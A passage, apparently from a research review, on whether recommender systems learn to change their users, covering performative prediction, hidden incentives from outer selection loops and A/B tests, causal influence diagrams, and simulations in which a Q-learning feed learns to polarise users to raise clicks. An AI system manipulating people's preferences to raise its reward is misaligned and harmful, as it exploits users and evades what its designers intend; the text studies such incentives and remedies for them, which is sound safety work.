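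*From Tokens to Behaviors* (2026) trains the model on sequences of several items, and rewards for later items count towards earlier ones. However, the rewards come from comparing the generated sequence with what the user did next in the log and with how often one item follows another in users' histories. If the model puts a political scandal first, the reader's logged clicks stay the same, so training can reward the model for predicting her later clicks but not for changing them.

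*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* comes closer to a user-level episode. It trains a retrieval model on the discounted return over a whole session, so a recommendation can be credited for what the user does later in that session, but not in later sessions. On logged data, the model had a higher estimated return than models trained to predict the next item or the next positive response.

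Extending GRPO to several sessions would require more than lengthening the episode. GRPO compares each outcome with the average for the user's starting state. Once the user has changed, the right comparison is with the value of her new state, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that using the old average introduces a growing bias. A company could add a learned value function, as older reinforcement learning recommenders had. It could also keep the short episode and choose a reward that depends on later behaviour, the approach suggested by the title of *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). With either change, the recommender could start to get more reward by altering the user.

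## Checking for optimisation outside the model: retraining, A/B tests and automatic tuning

A ranker that optimises only for the next click can still be part of a process that optimises for later outcomes. Engineers retrain it on clicks that its own recommendations have influenced, and they test new versions on users and keep the ones with the best results. Retraining can change users a great deal without favouring a model for doing so, but selecting versions by their results sometimes favours a model because it changed users.

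### Retraining on clicks the system has influenced

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The paper counts recommendations as another case, because they shape people's preferences and therefore what people consume.

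Suppose the news app predicts that a reader will click on a chess story with probability θ. The higher the prediction, the more prominently the app shows chess, and the keener she becomes. Her real click rate is

0.1 + 0.6θ

Each night the engineers reset θ to the click rate they saw that day. If θ starts at 0.5, she clicks on 40% of the chess stories, so the next prediction is 0.4. The predictions then fall to 0.34 and eventually settle at 0.25, where they match her click rate. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. The model is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it.

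The stable point need not have the lowest error. Count a click as 1 and no click as 0, and measure error by the squared difference between the outcome and θ. If her click rate is p, the expected error is

p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

Since p depends on θ, a learner could lower this error by changing her click rate as well as by predicting it better. Perdomo and colleagues define the optimum as the prediction with the lowest error once its own effect on the click rate is included. In this example, the optimum is θ = 0.

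| How the app arrives at θ | θ | Click rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining until it settles | 0.25 | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Minimising error, counting its own effect | 0 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Maximising clicks, counting its own effect | 1 | 70% | 0.30 |

As a forecast, θ = 0 is slightly wrong, because she still clicks on one chess story in ten. But it suppresses her interest in chess, which makes her easier to predict, like the bored reader earlier. Nightly retraining would not keep θ at 0. If the engineers set it there, the next day's click rate would be 10%, and retraining would start moving the prediction back towards 0.25. Only a learner that took its own influence on her into account would suppress her interest to make her easier to predict.

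The optimum can also push people towards extremes. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be restated with readers. Suppose half of the readers would click on a political story 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The app's prediction for each group then shifts that group's click rate up or down by a fifth of how far the prediction is above or below 50%. Retraining settles at predictions of 75% and 25%, which are accurate. The lowest error comes from predicting 83% and 17%, which exaggerates the difference between the groups but moves their real click rates to about 77% and 23%. This is close to Russell's argument that predictable users are worth creating, though the error is only about 2% lower than with retraining.

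Retraining doesn't always settle. Suppose readers tire of whatever the app promotes, so that a predicted click rate of θ leads to an actual rate of 1 − θ. If the model predicts 0.2, the app shows the story to few people, and they click 80% of the time. The retrained model predicts 0.8, so the app shows the story widely, the click rate drops to 20%, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is suitably curved and a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data. Under similar conditions, the stable points and the optima are close together.

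In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that directly minimise the error while accounting for the model's influence on the data. A company that trained its click predictor this way would give it an incentive to reduce its error by influencing users, which ordinary retraining does not provide.

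Perdomo and colleagues remark that anyone can recast performative prediction as reinforcement learning or as a contextual bandit. That description fits all three rows of the table, even though the reader's final click rate differs greatly between them. The framework also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the company deploys it. This is a poor assumption for a feed because a reader who has spent a month on chess may stay interested after the app stops promoting it.

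### Narrowing without an incentive

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interests do carry over from one step to the next. At each step, the system showed her 5 of 100 items, and she was more likely to click on items that interested her more. For about half of the items, each click increased her interest a little and each showing without a click reduced it.

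One of the simulated systems had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the five items she liked most. Although the system was myopic, its recommendations and her favourites quickly narrowed to the same five items. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn her interests from clicks, produced the same narrowing. Random recommendations did not, although her interests still drifted slowly.

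Another system maximised the simulated user's long-run clicks by choosing items according to how strongly her interest responded to a click. This foresight moved her interests away from their starting point much faster than any other system did, but in this simulation her interests also narrowed without foresight. An analyst who finds that the interests of a feed's users have narrowed therefore can't conclude from that alone that the feed had an incentive to narrow them.

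Jiang and colleagues also prove that a user's interests become extreme under very mild conditions, but this result uses their weaker definition of "degenerate", which requires only that, given unlimited time, the user's interest will at some point pass any chosen limit. Rare random swings can satisfy this definition even if the interest almost always returns to normal. The stronger definition requires the interest to move away without limit and never return. The proof for that case assumes a steady pull away from the middle, which is what one would want to establish about real people.

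The recommended remedies are random exploration and a growing supply of items. A little randomness made matters worse at first, because it helped the myopic system find items that hooked the user faster, and only larger amounts slowed the change. A growing supply worked better. At the highest growth rate, five new items arrived at every step, so a bandit that always showed unseen items first never had to show the user anything twice. A news app could avoid repeating individual stories this way, but not topics.

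Behaviour can narrow even if nobody's preferences change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. At each step every user picked one item, influenced by its appeal and its place in the list. The tenth item had to be more than six times as appealing as the first to be chosen over it. Chaney and colleagues then compared the overlap in similar users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

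When the systems were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they were retrained at every step, it kept rising, and users got no more value from what they chose. This happened with every system except random recommendation. The users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap, probably because the model had captured their tastes badly and steered them towards what other people liked. These users' clicks would look to the company like converging tastes, although their tastes never changed.

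In Dean and Morgenstern's model, users' preferences change in response to what they are shown. If a feed always shows users the available item closest to their preferences, the local variety in taste disappears, which they call mode collapse. A system can avoid this by showing each user a random mix of items chosen to balance around her original preferences. Her preferences then barely change, provided that the choice of items is rich enough and she becomes less impressionable over time. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* similarly finds that a bandit can polarise users' preferences when it explores less and exploits more.

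A design that keeps preferences stable could also block changes that people would welcome, such as those that follow from a good argument.

### Outer loops that reveal an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a harmless learner can start to exploit its effects on people when engineers add an outer loop, a slower process that selects among versions of the learner by their results. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. A feed can cause it by changing what its readers like or by driving some of them away. Losing readers who were hard to predict raises the feed's accuracy.

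Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things one might mean by saying that a learner has an incentive:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the chess example, there is an incentive to suppress the reader's interest, because suppressing it would cut the error from 0.1875 to 0.10, but nightly retraining hides this incentive.

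The outer loop in most of their experiments is population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the algorithm replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It can also make random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Even if each learner is entirely myopic, the copying favours any learner with good results, including results caused by its own earlier choices.

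Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating reduces its current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to its reward at the next step. This increases its total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, so a learner with γ = 0 should always defect. Such learners did defect when trained alone, but they often learned to cooperate under population-based training, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent.

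The other test has no explicit rewards. The learner has to predict two random numbers that both average 0, so the best prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step. A poor prediction now therefore makes a later one easy, much as suppressing an interest in chess would. Supervised learners passed this test on their own but often failed it when population-based training was added.

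The learners in the prisoner's dilemma sometimes cooperated even when the algorithm copied learners after every step, based on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this comes from a correlation between a learner's current and past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its current cooperation gets credit for the reward that its earlier cooperation produced.

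Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, can make the same mistake without an outer loop. With γ = 0, it mostly cooperated in 3 of the 5 runs in the paper's main text. The appendix covers 30 runs, including those five, and the learner failed in 10 of them. It failed only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an invented memory of doing badly by defecting and set its previous move to cooperation; otherwise it always learned to defect. Finding γ = 0 in a company's code is therefore good evidence that the learner is myopic, but not quite proof.

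#### The news simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article at the top increased interest in its topic among readers of that type. Readers also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict which article a reader would click on.

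Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the readership. In one condition, the learners only trained. In the other, the algorithm also replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. Over 20 trials, copying made the learners accurate sooner. It also made the readership and the readers' interests change faster, and the interests changed more in total. In a typical run, a single type of reader made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

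Recommenders might change readers more simply because they are more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared the conditions with and without copying at equal accuracy. Copying was associated with more change in readers when accuracy was above 60%, but with less change below that. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive.

In the simulation, articles change readers by design, so it provides no evidence that real news does. The results also held only if the mix of readers started out roughly even and changed faster than readers' interests did. The experiment does support the claim that selection can increase a change that was already happening, without anyone altering the measure of success. That measure was accuracy, so the selected learners gained from an audience that was easy to predict.

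#### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose hiding the incentive again through context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, a competitor gets the benefit. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. Learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time with small populations and copying at every step, but Q-learning stopped failing the tests altogether.

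Context swapping did not work in the news simulation. Under population-based training, it had no noticeable effect on how much readers changed, and for the other learners it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think it failed because the copies of the readership drift apart, so a swapped learner meets readers whose interests it hasn't learned. Swapping learners between different groups of real users would cause the same problem.

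### Whether company A/B testing is such a loop

A company that tests versions of its feed and launches the one with the best retention is also selecting by results. The clearest evidence that such selection can account for changes in users comes from Google's search advertising. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) warn that the effect measured during a test may not predict the effect after launch, when users have changed their behaviour in response. They studied "ads blindness", where users become less inclined to look at or click on ads, and its opposite, "ads sightedness".

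Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on drove these changes. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the paper, explains that showing more ads brings in more money at first but lowers their average quality, so people gradually look at and click on ads less and come back less often. The post adds that Google halved the number of ads on mobile devices because of this work.

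Google was therefore choosing a policy partly for how it would change people's habits. Here the incentive favoured treating people better, because they became more willing to look at ads once the ads were better. The policy concerned the number of ads rather than the order of search results or posts. But *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a summary by the same team, says that much of the method isn't specific to ads and could measure long-term changes in how often people visit a website. A company might well use that measure to choose a feed.

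#### How long the tests last

A test can reward a version only for changes whose benefits appear before the test ends. The man in the earlier example clicks on varied content 0.5 times per step. He clicks on topic X 0.3 times per step until he becomes a fan, and 0.7 times per step after that. Suppose each step is a day and a company compares its existing feed of varied content with a version that always shows X.

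| Daily chance that X makes him a fan | First day on which X is ahead for that day | First day on which X is ahead in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 70 | 160 |

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week, and YouTube tested its far-sighted ranker for three weeks. If the daily chance were one in ten, X would lose a one-week test but win a three-week test. The result also depends on the metric. Kuaishou tested its retention system for 100 days. If the daily chance were one in a hundred, X would lose a test of that length on total clicks but win it on clicks in the final week. A company that looks only at the end of a test ignores the clicks lost at the beginning, so it can favour changing users more than it would if it used a long discount horizon.

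Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, say that companies often have to base launch decisions on short tests. These tests can mislead when effects change as users learn, which is the subject of *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper about experiments at Microsoft. A redesign may get extra clicks because it is new, or lose some until people are used to it. If a company ends the test too early, it may select a design that people click on out of curiosity.

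Optimisation through short tests can still have a long horizon. If a company launches whichever version has the best predicted long-term result, a two-week test can select for changes that take months. Huang and colleagues estimate long-term effects from short-term metrics, users' attributes and which version each user received. Their method did better than existing ones on data from two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users. The Google team built a similar predictive model for ads. Such a test will still miss any change in users that doesn't show up in the short-term metrics.

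Companies are still interested in such methods. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) discusses lessons from industry, drawing on work about combining short-term proxies, a long-run experiment with audio ads on the radio service Pandora, and an article from Meta's analysts on why fewer notifications can be better. Like Google's work, the last two concern how often a company interrupts people, so they are weaker evidence about the content that a ranker chooses to show.

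#### Spillovers between groups

In the news simulation, each learner had its own readers, but the two groups in an A/B test usually share friends and creators, and often training data. Suppose a new version encourages angry replies, and these draw people back to the app. Users of the old version will see many of the replies too, and some of them will also come back more often. The test will then understate the new version's effect.

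This weakens selection in the same way as context swapping, because a competing version receives part of the benefit. The effect matters most for changes that spread between people, such as a new tone of argument. A change confined to one person, such as a habit of opening the app at breakfast, counts fully towards the version that caused it, as long as the company keeps that person in the same group.

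#### How much selection takes place

In the news simulation, population-based training made a selection every ten steps and copied the learned parameters. Companies select less often. Microsoft runs thousands of experiments a year, according to *Novelty and Primacy*, but they are spread over products as different as Bing, Office and Xbox. Many tests also compare designs, such as a new input feature or layout, and engineers then retrain the winning design on everyone's data. This retraining may erase what the tested version had learned about influencing its own test group.

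A choice between two versions conveys at most one bit of information, so even 1,000 tests of a single feed would convey at most 1,000 bits, and noisy results reduce that further. A neural network with millions of parameters learns far more from billions of clicks, so A/B tests are unlikely to teach a ranker any subtle way of influencing people. But 1,000 bits could be plenty for choosing the fifteen or so weights in a ranking formula like X's. If a high weight on replies makes people more argumentative and argumentative people return more often, engineers could find that weight with a modest number of long tests, without needing to know why it worked.

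The learners in Krueger's experiments varied by chance, but an engineer designing a new version may propose a change *because* she expects it to form a habit. A single test is then enough to select it. In that case the foresight is the engineer's, and evidence of it is more likely to be in design documents than in code.

Automatic tuning comes closer to Krueger's experiments, because software proposes the versions and selects among them without waiting for an engineer. One example is the cross-entropy method, the control in Kuaishou's 100-day test, which tries many settings of the ranking weights, keeps those with the best results and generates new settings around them. The analyst needs to know what result such a tuner compares, how long it waits for that result, and whether each setting keeps the same users between rounds. A tuner that compares clicks within a single request is as myopic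 as the ranker, but one that compares how often the same users return over a month can reward a setting for changing those users so that they return more often.

Companies could adapt context swapping by assigning every user to a new group each day. If one version built a habit in its users on Monday, their extra visits on Tuesday would be spread across all the versions, so the test would no longer reward that version for the habit. Reshuffling would also hide the damage from a version that slowly drives people away, which Google's long experiments were designed to detect.

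## Testing for an incentive to change the user

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a system's decisions, its rewards and the causal links between them. Once an analyst knows what a feed optimises and how far ahead it plans, the graph can show whether changing the user could increase the feed's reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a recommender that maximises clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to each person's interests, but not to show polarising posts that make people's clicks more predictable.

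### Drawing the feed as a graph

The graph has a node for each decision, a node for each reward, and nodes for anything else that matters, such as the user's opinions. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it chooses. Arrows never form a loop, so something that changes over time, such as the user's interest in politics, needs a separate node for each day.

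In a diagram of the news app, one path runs from today's story to today's click and then to today's reward. The designers intend this path, because the app earns reward along it by showing the reader something she already likes. A longer path runs from today's story to her preferences tomorrow, then to tomorrow's click and tomorrow's reward. Along this path the app earns reward by changing her preferences, which the designers do not intend. If the app is myopic, it does not choose today's story to increase tomorrow's reward. The analyst then leaves tomorrow's reward out of the diagram, and the path through her preferences no longer leads to a reward.

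In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if its decision would still matter when it could affect the reward only through X. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U]

U is the total reward when the system acts optimally. U_X(d) is the total reward when the system acts in the same way but X takes the value it would have had under decision d. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows an incentive to change X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward.

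The app chooses between showing a weather report and a political scandal. At γ = 0.9, the best policy shows the scandal, for a return of 6.8. If the reader's later click rate stayed where the weather report would have left it, the return would drop to 5.9. Because the returns differ, the app has an instrumental control incentive on her later interest in the news. At γ = 0 the two returns are equal, so the app has no such incentive.

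The definition can also apply to an app that does not change its reader. At γ = 0.3, the weather report is the better choice, with a return of 0.86 against the scandal's 0.80. If the app could show the weather report and still get the reader to follow the scandal, its return would be 0.90. The incentive to change her therefore exists, but the gain of about 0.04 is smaller than the 0.1 clicks the app would lose today by showing the scandal.

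The theorem is more useful for ruling out an incentive than for establishing one. The incentive requires a path from the story through the reader's preferences to a reward, but whether a path creates the incentive, and how strong it is, depends on numbers that the graph does not contain. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that the analyst must already know what causes what. A graph cannot settle the objection that making people more predictable is hard, because that objection concerns the size of an effect.

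*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an earlier version of the method overstated incentives by including events the system could not bring about. For example, a reader's opinions before she installed the app affect her clicks, but no story can change them now. The path therefore has to start at the decision, and it also has to end at a reward. If a story makes her gloomy but her mood never affects her clicks, the gloom is a side effect and the app has no incentive to cause it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this to intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a path.

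To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so a change in her opinions no longer affects the reward. The model has to predict what she would have clicked on before the feed influenced her. They suggest that one way to do this is to train the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the feed offered it on its own. Kenton and colleagues object that the incentive can return at this step, through the clicks used to train the user model.

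### Learnable and exploited tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) draw a graph that separates the feed's records of a user from what the user thinks. In their example, two students have clicked on the same articles about student politics, Alice out of interest and Bob because his friends were in the photos. A graph of the records alone would leave out both this difference and the path by which articles can change a person's interests.

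Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a feed manipulates the user's opinions to get more engagement in the long run. They give two definitions:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests. This means that it can affect them and that the effect would raise its expected reward.
- The system *exploits* tampering if its learned policy makes a different recommendation, in at least one state, from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

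At γ = 0.9, the news app exploits tampering, because it would switch to the weather report if the scandal had no later effect. At γ = 0.3, it shows the weather report whether or not the scandal has a later effect. Tampering is still learnable, at least if we ignore today's lost click, but the app does not exploit it.

A system can meet the condition for exploitation without harming anyone. For example, a far-sighted feed would meet it by dropping clickbait because clickbait would put readers off the news. The condition is also hard to check on a live system, because no company can train on real people who are unaffected by recommendations.

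### Tampering with transitions

A feed that makes a reader more interested in politics changes how likely a political story is to lead to a click, which is part of the transition function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that such a feed is not tampering with its reward function, even though the reader's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward, because the feed still gets 1 point per click. A program that rewrote its own scoring so that a click earned 10 points instead of 1 would be tampering with its reward function.

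The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering do not apply to feeds. These remedies assume that the hidden variable the designers want to protect has no effect on what the system observes next. In a feed, that variable is the user's preferences, which affect her clicks. The state must reflect those clicks for the feed to learn which recommendations worked.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think one remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose could carry over in theory. The company would reward the feed according to a model of the user's initial preferences. But such a model goes out of date, so if a user takes up politics of her own accord, the feed will keep showing her very little of it. To update the model safely, the company would have to separate changes in preference that the feed caused from those that would have happened anyway.

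Carroll and colleagues (2024) treat the reward function as changing, because each version of a person evaluates the same recommendation differently. This is compatible with Kasirzadeh and Evans's account because theirs describes the number the company calculates. The formula for that number stays the same while the person whose clicks go into it changes.

### A simulated feed that learns to polarise

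Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would exploit tampering. The feed makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. The state consists of six numbers: how many posts the feed has shown from each type of source, and how many of those the user has clicked. It does not include the user's politics.

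The simulation has five users. The strongly left-wing user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on any others with probability 0.1. The moderately left-wing user has probabilities of 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these. The centrist clicks on centrist posts with probability 0.4 and on the rest with probability 0.2. Whenever the feed shows a left-wing user a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Left-wing posts likewise raise right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing posts, while the centrist's probabilities stay fixed.

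Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning without a neural network because it provably converges towards the best policy. Deep Q-learning might have learned a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. They then ran the trained feed for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user.

For left-wing users, the feed mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts in the first quarter of an episode, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrist users what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

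The obvious objection is that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into the simulation. They based it on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they chose the rule and its strength themselves. The best plan for the feed depends heavily on that strength. Suppose a user has already been identified as strongly left-wing. If the feed shows her only left-wing posts, it gets 12 clicks on average. Opening with one right-wing post loses 0.3 of a click, so it increases the total only if the post raises her left-wing click rate by more than about 2.6%, from 0.40 to 0.41. If each right-wing post raised that rate by a tenth, the best plan would open with seven of them and get about 18 clicks. If each raised it by only 1%, the best plan would be to show her only left-wing posts.

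The simulation is therefore no evidence that feeds polarise real people. It proves that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such an effect from clicks alone, accept fewer clicks early on to use it, and use it differently on different people. The algorithm had no information about politics and received no reward for changing anyone. The centrist is a useful control, because the feed did not adopt a polarising strategy for the one user it could not affect. The strategy also meets the definition of exploitation, because if posts had no effect on users, the feed would gain nothing by continuing to show right-wing posts to someone it had identified as left-wing.

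Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude baseline policy that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had the highest click rate. It earned about as much reward as the trained feed. They find this worrying because Q-learning kept converging on a harmful strategy when a gentler one did nearly as well. However, ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the baseline also accidentally polarised users, and the comparison does not show how well a feed could do without changing them.

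In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by this work, Sparr (2022) studied a different danger by giving simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation, as an operator with a political aim might. Sparr warns that such rewards could be used in the future, but does not claim to prove that anyone uses them now.

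### Learning how preferences change

A company could learn the rule for preference change from its logs instead of writing it by hand. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a new recommender goes live. They train a neural network on sequences of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from her history. Nobody can observe preferences, so the researchers convert the estimate into a prediction of her next choice and train the network on what she chose. The conversion requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

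To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they start from the user's real history. The new recommender produces a list, the network simulates her choice from it, and they add both to the history, then repeat. This estimates how her preferences would develop under a system she has never used.

The forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", changes they are prepared to trust, instead of defining bad ones. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, which is how her preferences would develop if she received random recommendations. They then give the items she chooses three scores, based on her preferences at that moment, her initial preferences, and her natural preferences. A video that she loves now but would have hated initially raises the first score and lowers the second.

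Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences to check the method. The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic model. Users with particular tastes also choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. These are the predictable users Russell describes, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. The "penalised" policies in the table were trained on all three scores, and the others only on current preferences.

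| Policy | Scored by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised long-horizon | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon policy got the most engagement by current preferences, but its total was 35% worse than the myopic policy's. The myopic policy's total was 40% worse than the penalised long-horizon policy's. The penalised policy was trained to maximise the total, so its high total mainly shows that the training worked. The other two policies weren't trained on the total, so the 35% gap between them is better evidence that planning ahead led to more unwanted change, in a simulation designed to make that possible.

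Among the penalised policies, the long-horizon one did better than the myopic one because it could also plan to keep users close to the safe shifts. Planning ahead was therefore not harmful in itself. The penalised long-horizon policy got 30% less engagement than the ordinary long-horizon policy, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight, though a company might not.

The totals in the table rely on the simulation's true rules, and no company knows the equivalent rules for real users. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated policies with the learned model instead, it ranked them correctly but overestimated the total for the harmful one. Its estimate for the unpenalised long-horizon policy was 7.17, against a true total of 3.36, while its estimate for the penalised policy was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. A company could therefore use such a model to choose between two recommenders,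 but should be wary of using it to decide whether one is safe enough to launch.

Treating random recommendations as "natural" is also debatable. In the simulation, they too moved users' preferences, away from the region that the other policies favoured. A person shown random posts would still have a feed, though a strange one.

More recent work uses language models to simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user has a profile of preferences, a memory of recent choices and a full history. The language model periodically updates the profile from that history. The paper studies whether recommendations narrow, not whether the recommender has an incentive to narrow them. But researchers could adapt the simulation to test for exploitation by training a far-sighted recommender twice, once with users whose profiles update and once with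 users whose profiles stay fixed, and comparing the recommendations. They would also need evidence that the simulated users' preferences change as real people's do.

### Planning around the user's preferences

A company may want a feed that plans ahead without gaining from changes in its users. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train one in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to write down which beliefs a feed should promote.

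A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. If the news app's default is the weather report, then at γ = 0.9 the scandal scores 5.9 and the weather report 6.0, so the app shows the weather report. Unlike a myopic app, this one can still plan for other future effects. If accurate forecasts make the reader open the app more often, and the designers consider that a fair way to gain reward, the extra visits count in full.

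Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained as if the person will stay put gains nothing from pushing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed could respond to a reader's new interest in politics without having had any incentive to create it. This reduces the problem of outdated preference models, provided the feed starts each decision from her current preferences.

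To apply the method, designers have to estimate how preferences would develop by default. They can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences usually change, or hold preferences fixed. Experiments can provide this estimate only for effects one step ahead. In an A/B test, designers can show one group the scandal and another the weather report, but they cannot make a group see the scandal and then develop as if it had seen the weather report. They therefore need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of a person count as delicate.

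Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the system to influence readers' loyalty to the service. When population-based training selected the best learners, they scored each learner as if readers' interests had developed by default. Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended.

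The drift did not stop, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some change. An accurate recommender caused more because it repeatedly showed each reader the same topics. Context swapping reduced the drift early on by slowing learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

### Whether removing the incentive is enough

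Removing the incentive to change users protects them only if the system's behaviour without that incentive is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. But they also say that stability could fail, because the content that most interests a person, given her current views, may also radicalise her. This is the loop that reallyeli described in reply to zdgroff, and it requires no incentive to change anyone.

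Carroll and colleagues made the same criticism of myopic systems in 2022, citing the simulations by Jiang and colleagues and by Chaney and colleagues. In their own simulation, the myopic policy pushed preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon policy, but less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why a shorter horizon can help or hurt. It rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can make slow influence not worthwhile. In the earlier example, pushing topic X on a man increased the system's total reward only beyond a certain horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a one-way change in a person. If the change allows a higher average reward than any policy could get without it, a system with a long enough horizon will cause it. But a system with a short horizon also ignores later losses. For example, a feed may show clickbait to get clicks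 even if readers then lose trust in the feed. A longer horizon would lead it to stop, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

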